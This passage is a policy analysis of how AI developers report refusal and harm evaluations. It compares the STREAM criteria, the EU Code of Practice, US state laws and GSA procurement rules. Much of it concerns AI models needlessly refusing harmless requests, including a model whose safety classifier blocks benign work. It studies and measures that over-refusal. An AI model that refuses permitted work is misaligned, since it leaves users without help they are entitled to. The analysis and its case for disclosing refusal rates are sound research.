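Outsiders can check a report against the criteria, but it takes judgement. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded three reports that came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Two of the researchers graded most tests independently, all three researchers settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so it would be worthwhile for other people to repeat the grading.

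| Report | Criteria at least partly met, best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The companies could have improved their reporting just by copying one another. On a test of virology knowledge, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals. Of the 23 criteria, 16 had been partly or fully met by at least one company. No company gave an example question or stated what results would have changed its conclusion.

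The same virology test shows why small details matter. OpenAI used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When the test's creators later required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed the format, but readers also needed to know that it might be too easy to separate the two models.

### Would STREAM work for refusal tests?

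Much of STREAM would also apply to refusal comparisons, but it treats refusals as interference with the measurement. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a set of biology questions but refuses 40% of them at random. It will score 42%, and a reader who doesn't know about the refusals will underestimate the model's knowledge of biology. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose which safeguards were on and, where relevant, how many questions the model refused, which in a refusal test is the result itself.

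| STREAM criteria | Use in a refusal test |
|---|---|
| Number of questions and an example | Keep, with separate counts and examples for harmful and harmless prompts |
| Grader, instructions and agreement with people | Keep |
| Model version and active safeguards | Keep |
| Average result, uncertainty and number of runs | Keep, and add the share of prompts that ever got an unsafe answer |
| Results under other conditions | Keep, especially with safeguards on and off |
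| Methods of getting the best performance | Change, to separate ordinary use from attacks |
| Scores that would show a danger is present or absent | Change, to set a limit for each of the two error rates |
| Human baseline | Replace with other models' results on the same prompts |
| Forecast of future capability | Drop, or replace with a date for retesting |

Testers who run each prompt several times should also report another figure, because an average doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. If a tester sends 100 harmful prompts ten times each and gets 20 unsafe answers, the harm rate is 2%. Those answers could come from two prompts that fail every time or from 20 prompts that each fail once. An attacker who tries each prompt ten times would succeed with 2% of the prompts in the first case and 20% in the second.

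The criteria on getting the best performance need the biggest change. When testers measure knowledge, they should push the model as hard as they can, because a low score might only mean that they didn't try hard enough. When they measure the benign refusal rate, they shouldn't search for wording that gets past a refusal, because ordinary users don't spend weeks doing that. Both approaches are useful for measuring the harm rate, but testers should report the results in separate columns.

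Human experts are a natural baseline for virology knowledge, since a model that matches them could replace scarce expertise. No similar threshold exists for refusals, where experts are more useful earlier, for deciding which requests a model should answer.

### Advice from a dataset paper

Zaghouani and colleagues recommend that anyone who tests a model on their Kazakh prompts report a rate for each category and examples of typical failures. Testers should also state the system prompt, the sampling settings, any safety settings and how they identified refusals.

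It leaves out the benign refusal rate, which makes the researchers' own results hard to interpret. GPT-4o refused 50.5% of their health prompts, and they describe the categories with the highest refusal rates as closely aligned with common safety policies. But if the other health prompts are like the harmless one they print, about feeling dizzy, 50.5% is a bad result. Their phrase-matching program also counts safety warnings and referrals to support services as refusals, so some of the answers it counted may have been good.

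The paper has no procedure for checking whether people follow the advice. The researchers could create one fairly easily by making following the reporting list a condition of access to the full dataset, because anyone who wants it already has to apply and agree to a usage policy.

### How the three proposals compare

None of the three requires a benign refusal rate:

| | Paired rates | Settings | Prompt set | Categories |
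|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation Cards** | No; only how the tester classified refusals | Detailed in the checklist, but the automatic check covers very few | Sources, coverage and possible leaks into training data | How the overall score relates to the scores for subgroups |
| **STREAM** | No; only the number of refusals, where they affected the test | Version, safeguards, prompting, sampling and grader | Number of questions, an example and how the tester chose any subset | No; covers only chemical and biological tests |
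| **Kazakh dataset advice** | No | System prompt, sampling, safety settings and method of identifying refusals | Not in the advice, though the paper describes the prompts | A rate for each category |

Omitting the benign refusal rate makes sense for tests of ability, because a model can't get a good mathematics score by refusing every question. It can get a low harm rate that way, so a harm rate needs the benign refusal rate beside it. Adding that rate to any of these formats would take one line, and the main work would be running the extra test.

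### Governments and standards bodies

In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2. These tests would seem to include refusal tests with an automated grader. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March and described the goal as voluntary adoption of practices that make tests valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST's *New Report* announced a second document, NIST AI 800-3, on statistical models for analysing benchmark results.

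The international network of government AI institutes, now called NAAIMES, has taken a narrower approach. Its July best practice document (NAAIMES, 2026) groups refusal testing with red teaming, the adversarial search for weaknesses. It excludes both, along with how to interpret results, and therefore has no recommendation on benign refusal rates. The grouping is understandable for jailbreaks but odd for harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process, because they aren't adversarial.

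The UK AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have both published guidance on measuring what models can do. McCaslin and colleagues recommend the institute's advice on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Reed and colleagues cite the forum's 2025 report on capability assessments to support using human experts' scores as a threshold for ruling out a risk. Elicitation and expert thresholds suit tests of knowledge better than tests of refusals.

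An international standard that Singapore has proposed for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, may come closer to a common reporting format. It would cover benchmarks and red teaming. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), more than 35 national bodies attended the April meeting that considered it. By June a working group had prepared a draft. According to the abstract published by ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, the standard will give requirements and guidance on assessing quality, including safety, and on interpreting and documenting results. The abstract doesn't mention refusals, but a benign refusal rate would fit under either safety or quality.

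### A common form or a common test?

To make companies' figures easier to compare, developers can fill in the same form about their own tests, or an outside organisation can run one test on every model.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to add little work for a company that already tests rigorously. They provide a three-page template and found, when they wrote sample answers, that many criteria needed only a few sentences. A company that has never checked its grader against human judgments would have more to do, but it should do that check whether or not it uses STREAM.

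The form's main weakness is that it can't make different tests comparable. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic both completed every field honestly, readers couldn't tell which company's model was safer, because the two companies use different prompts. Readers also have to trust what each company writes about itself.

A reporting form helps more when organisations use the same public benchmark and get different scores, which is common. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than five points. GPT-5's published scores on one mathematics test range from 84.7% to 98.9%. If the settings were listed beside each score, readers might be able to work out why the scores differ.

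An outside test allows a direct comparison. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists results for models from eight developers on the 2024 version of AIR-Bench, where 1 is the best score:

| | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Content safety risks | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
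| Societal risks | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

GPT-5 had the best average, but Claude did better on content safety and societal risks. Even a complete set of system cards from that time would not have allowed this comparison. AIR-Bench contains only risky prompts, so the table, as is common, doesn't show how often models refuse harmless ones. Using the same test for every company makes the results consistent, but any flaw in the test affects the whole ranking.

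Outside evaluation also takes a lot of work to maintain. MLCommons explains that keeping a shared prompt set useful requires ways to detect stale prompts, a reserve of replacements, quality checks on new prompts, and a broad group of contributors. MLCommons also has to document this work well enough for an audit. Replacing a tenth of AILuminate's 12,000 hidden prompts in one language would mean writing and checking 1,200 new ones. Adding a harmless counterpart to each would double that number.

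Governments could pay for some of this work. NIST has started a voluntary programme called AITE, which, according to Defense One (2026), gives developers blind test data along with common metrics and scoring. Its first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet help compare refusals. The same arrangement could work for a hidden set of harmful and harmless requests if NIST kept the data secure.

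The outside test is clearly better for ranking companies, because a form can't correct for different prompts. The form is better for checking what a company claims about its own product, including safeguards and system prompts that an outsider may not be able to switch on and off. Leaderboards should fill in the form too, since their results depend just as much on settings and graders. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when a company hires outside testers, each side should fill in the parts it knows best. For a refusal test, the outside tester would describe the prompts and the grader, and the developer would describe the model version and the safeguards.

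## What does the law require, and who resists a common standard?

Evaluation Cards and STREAM are voluntary, but the European Union and California already require the largest developers to report on some safety evaluations, and New York will do so from January 2027. These rules deal mainly with catastrophic harms, and none lists a benign refusal rate among the contents of a report. US federal agencies have come closer to regulating refusals, though only for the models they buy.

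### The EU's model reports

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed but voluntary way to meet these duties. Developers can comply by other means, but those that sign the Code get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the research centre CSET.

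The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's options include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

A developer that signs the Code must write a Model Report before it puts a model on the EU market. These are the contents most relevant to refusals:

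- the topics on which the developer intends the model to refuse, and the system prompt
- every evaluation result relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how the developer ran and scored the test
- how scores differ between model versions and test settings
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with testers getting the most they can out of the model

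This covers many of the settings that readers need to interpret a harm rate. The samples are the weakest item. If 10% of a test's labels were wrong, five random samples would contain no wrong labels 59% of the time. But the AI Office, the Commission body that receives the reports, can ask for more.

The list doesn't include a benign refusal rate. A developer could include one as a result relevant to systemic risk, but could also reasonably leave it out, because refusing a biologist's question isn't a systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge the tradeoff in the Code's preamble, where they encourage ways of reducing biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Refusal rates on harmless biology questions would be the natural evidence of success, but the preamble doesn't require anyone to measure them.

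Model Reports may also leave out many of the harms covered in a typical system card. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large numbers of people. They must also consider other risks, such as those to public mental health, but can leave out any they judge not to be systemic. A decline in how well ChatGPT handles conversations about self-harm, like the one OpenAI reported in August, might therefore never appear in a Model Report.

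### California and New York

California passed its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The law requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and the role of any outside evaluators. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a lighter report for developers that make less than $500 million.

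The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, autonomous crime such as cyberattacks, and loss of control. A developer can summarise its assessment of these risks without giving a refusal rate. A summary that gives a harm rate still has little room to describe the system prompt, the grader and the number of prompts. Anthropic's system cards already contain more than such a summary would.

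New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the act requires the same transparency reports as California's law and defines catastrophic risk the same way, so a developer should be able to write one report for both states. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If those rules can cover what transparency reports contain, the office could ask for refusal rates without a new law.

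### Who sees the reports?

The fullest reports go to regulators:

| | Government receives | Public receives |
|---|---|---|
| **EU, under the Code** | The full Model Report, with redactions only for national security | A summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, without sensitive commercial details |
| **California** | Reports of safety incidents, and confidential summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models | The transparency report, and a safety framework that the developer may redact |
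| **New York, from January 2027** | Reports of safety incidents | A transparency report and safety framework like California's |

The AI Office will be able to compare how several companies tested their models, but buyers won't, because the office must keep commercially confidential information secret. Reporters can't get the confidential risk summaries through California's public records law either. According to CalMatters, the state exempted the summaries from that law.

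Some secrecy makes sense for the same reasons that testers keep dangerous prompts private. But a benign refusal rate gives little help to an attacker, so there is no comparable safety reason to share it only with regulators.

### Why do these laws leave out harmless requests?

These laws probably omit the benign refusal rate because of their purpose rather than through an oversight. A regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe wants to know whether a model is too dangerous to release. A model that refuses every request would rightly pass, because nobody could use it to build a weapon. The benign refusal rate becomes necessary when someone has to choose between models or judge whether a developer has made a good tradeoff.

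A regulator still has a good reason to ask for the benign refusal rate. Customers will complain about safeguards that block a lot of harmless work, and the developer may then loosen them. Claude Opus 5.5 became much less restrictive on SecureBio's benign prompts within a week. Its refusals of hazardous prompts barely changed, but a less careful adjustment could have let more hazardous prompts through. A regulator that knew the earlier benign refusal rate could have guessed that a change was coming and asked to see the new results.

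### What federal buyers ask for

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make sure that the language models they buy are truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance from the director of the White House budget office, requires agencies to ask each vendor for a usage policy, a model card or similar document, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask which types of output the safety filters restrict, what instructions the system prompt contains on uncertain or disputed questions, and how the model scored on tests of bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy.

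A benign refusal rate could count as a measure of helpfulness, but Vought doesn't ask for one in his memo. Anthropic's table of refusal rates and OpenAI's chart without figures would both meet the memo's minimum. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other agencies, tried to restrict refusals directly. Under its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Vendors wouldn't have had to retrain a model or change its weights, so the ban would have applied mainly to filters and system prompts. For a product like Claude Opus 5, whose classifier can cause more needless refusals than the model itself, the clause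 could have removed the classifier's blocks but not the model's own refusals.

Civil rights groups objected to a related part of the draft, which let the government use a model for "any lawful government purpose". In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), they argued that this wording "creates a critical governance gap". GSA dropped the ban on refusals in June, as Wiley reported in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*.

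The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. Vendors have seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's guardrails or worsens its performance. A vendor that loosened its safeguards would clearly have to report it. If it tightened them and the model began refusing more harmless requests, the vendor would have to report that only if it counted as worse performance.

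An agency could use its right to test a model by sending it the harmless requests that its own staff make. The refusal rate would be more useful to that agency than any published figure, but other buyers might never see it. In the March draft, GSA treated its benchmarks and test data as government property that it had no obligation to disclose.

### Proposals to go further

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed making California's law the national standard, arguing in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". That is true, since a developer can publish an accurate report about a dangerous model. But transparency would be more useful if the reports contained figures that outsiders could compare.

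The EU Code's drafters want more people to check the reports. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. A few experts could easily miss a poorly chosen prompt set in a long Model Report, especially if several companies released models in the same month.

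No bill or regulator's proposal seems to require developers to publish a benign refusal rate. The Commission could add this requirement when it next revises the Code, so that any developer reporting a harm rate would also have to report a matching benign refusal rate. The revision would need to put both rates in the public summary, because otherwise only the AI Office would see them.

GSA's clause is a temporary departure from the normal acquisition rules, and the agency plans a formal rulemaking with a public comment period. Anyone who wants federal vendors to disclose refusal rates could propose that requirement then.

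### Would a legal standard freeze poor tests?

A law that named a particular test could outlast the test's usefulness. If lawmakers had required XSTest in 2023, developers could now meet the requirement easily, even with models that do badly on newer tests such as FalseReject. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best safety methods "remains an evolving challenge".

The Code's drafters responded by not naming specific tests. Signatories must use evaluations that are at least state of the art, and the drafters want the Commission to review the Code regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Reviews every two years may be too infrequent to keep a list of approved prompt sets current, but they are frequent enough for a list of facts to disclose, because readers still need to know the system prompt and the grader, as they did in 2023.

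This flexibility makes results harder to compare, because developers can choose different state-of-the-art tests. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring developers to run a shared test as well as their own, with an outside body updating the shared test regularly. The risk of freezing a bad test is therefore a strong reason not to write prompts or scoring rules into law, but it is a weak argument against requiring developers to disclose what they used.

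### Training to the test

Once a score matters, developers will train their models to improve it, whether the score is used in a law, a voluntary standard or a leaderboard. If Scale AI had been required to publish only the risk score of the NVIDIA model it trained, it would have had good reason to keep training the model to improve that score, even though needless refusals had increased.

Paired reporting and hidden prompts both help, but a developer can still learn what kinds of prompts the testers like and neglect everything else.

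A legal pass mark would make the problem worse. If the maximum harm rate were 5%, a developer at 5.2% would have a strong incentive to make its model refuse borderline requests, while one at 4.8% would have little reason to improve. Under a disclosure rule, every improvement would count a little, and a product's legality would not depend on a single number. The Code is closer to a disclosure rule, because developers choose and justify their own limits on systemic risk instead of meeting a common score.

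### Whose usage policy?

Developers can reasonably disagree about which requests a model should answer, and a single official set of correct answers would override those differences. Overriding vendors' policies can be contentious. GSA's draft would have required vendors to allow any lawful government use, even when their own policies prohibited it, but the agency abandoned that requirement within months.

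A standard doesn't need an official answer key, though. In a Model Report, the developer lists the topics it intends the model to refuse, and testers can use that list to sort refusals into deliberate ones and mistakes. Suppose a model refuses 12 out of 100 requests that most people would consider harmless, and 7 concern topics on the developer's list. The developer would report a benign refusal rate of 12%, with 7 points from deliberate refusals and 5 from mistakes. A buyer mostly cares about the total, because a deliberate refusal is just as inconvenient as an accidental one, but the developer's engineers can do more about the mistakes.

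Differences between companies' policies are a reason not to set a common limit on refusals. They also make disclosure more valuable, because a buyer who disagrees with a company's policy needs to know how often it will cause the model to refuse their requests.

### Small companies and open models

The burden of a new reporting duty depends on who has to comply. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to GSA's June draft, including that it might exclude open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

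Because of the comments, contractors no longer have to pass certain rules about foreign control down to suppliers of fully open models, whose code, training data and weights are all public. The exemption doesn't cover models with only public weights, which make up most of the models that companies call open.

Lawmakers have also protected smaller developers. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail in an EU Model Report. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, but leaves that to future legislation. The EU Code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face its safety duties. They also warned that the AI Act's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, could cover hundreds of models within a few years. If the Commission doesn't raise the threshold, the complaint about costs will become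 much stronger.

The cost of reporting refusal rates depends mostly on how much work the developer has to do from scratch. Writing expert biology prompts is expensive, but any company that can release a model can run a free public set such as XSTest. Outsiders can test an open model, so its developer's figure matters less. The developer can't know what filters a bank or a hospital will add, so whoever deploys the model should report on those.

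Small developers therefore have a good case against a uniform legal duty to commission expensive tests, but a much weaker one against filling in a short form about tests they have already run.

### Legal exposure

A company that publishes a high harm rate for self-harm may later have that figure used against it in a lawsuit. This is a problem for any standard, but probably a bigger one for a voluntary standard, because a company that discloses its failures looks worse than a rival that doesn't. Disclosure would be less of a disadvantage if every large developer had to do it.

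Contractors that resell other companies' models have a different worry. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, warned in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that GSA's June draft could have "a chilling effect" on contractors' use of AI. It said that a contractor would have to certify facts that model developers don't normally share, and would face liability "for circumstances beyond its control". The complaint is fair, because a reseller can't report a model's refusal rate if the developer won't say which safeguards are on. The duty to report should fall on whoever controls the safeguards.

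Lawmakers can limit the legal risk without giving up disclosure. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments to SB 53 exempted reasonable, good-faith statements from the bill's ban on false or misleading statements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Samwald and colleagues state in the Code that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and a similar rule could cover test results. These protections would not necessarily stop a private lawsuit, but keeping results secret might not help either, since a court could order the company to hand them over.

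### Opposition from the US administration

On 19 November 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. He also said that AI's "bad elements" need careful management. According to GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, an earlier executive order opposes state laws in particular, on the grounds that a "patchwork" of different rules would burden start-ups.

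California and New York have so far avoided conflicting definitions of a harmless request by adopting the same transparency report. A different definition in each state would be a nuisance, especially for small companies, and a single federal format would prevent that more completely. American companies that sell advanced models in Europe have to document their safety tests for the EU anyway.

The objection applies to state mandates and, in its broader form, to any demanding regulation, but not to a voluntary standard. The administration's own standards agency, NIST, has drafted voluntary guidance on benchmark tests, and federal agencies already require documents from vendors as a condition of sale.

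Those agencies could ask for refusal rates without any new regulation. Vought allows them to use vendors' disclosures when choosing between bids if they list the relevant factors when they invite offers. A public health agency could announce that it will compare each model's harm rate and benign refusal rate on biology questions, measured with the safeguards its staff would use. Vendors that didn't want to publish the figures could decline to bid. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.
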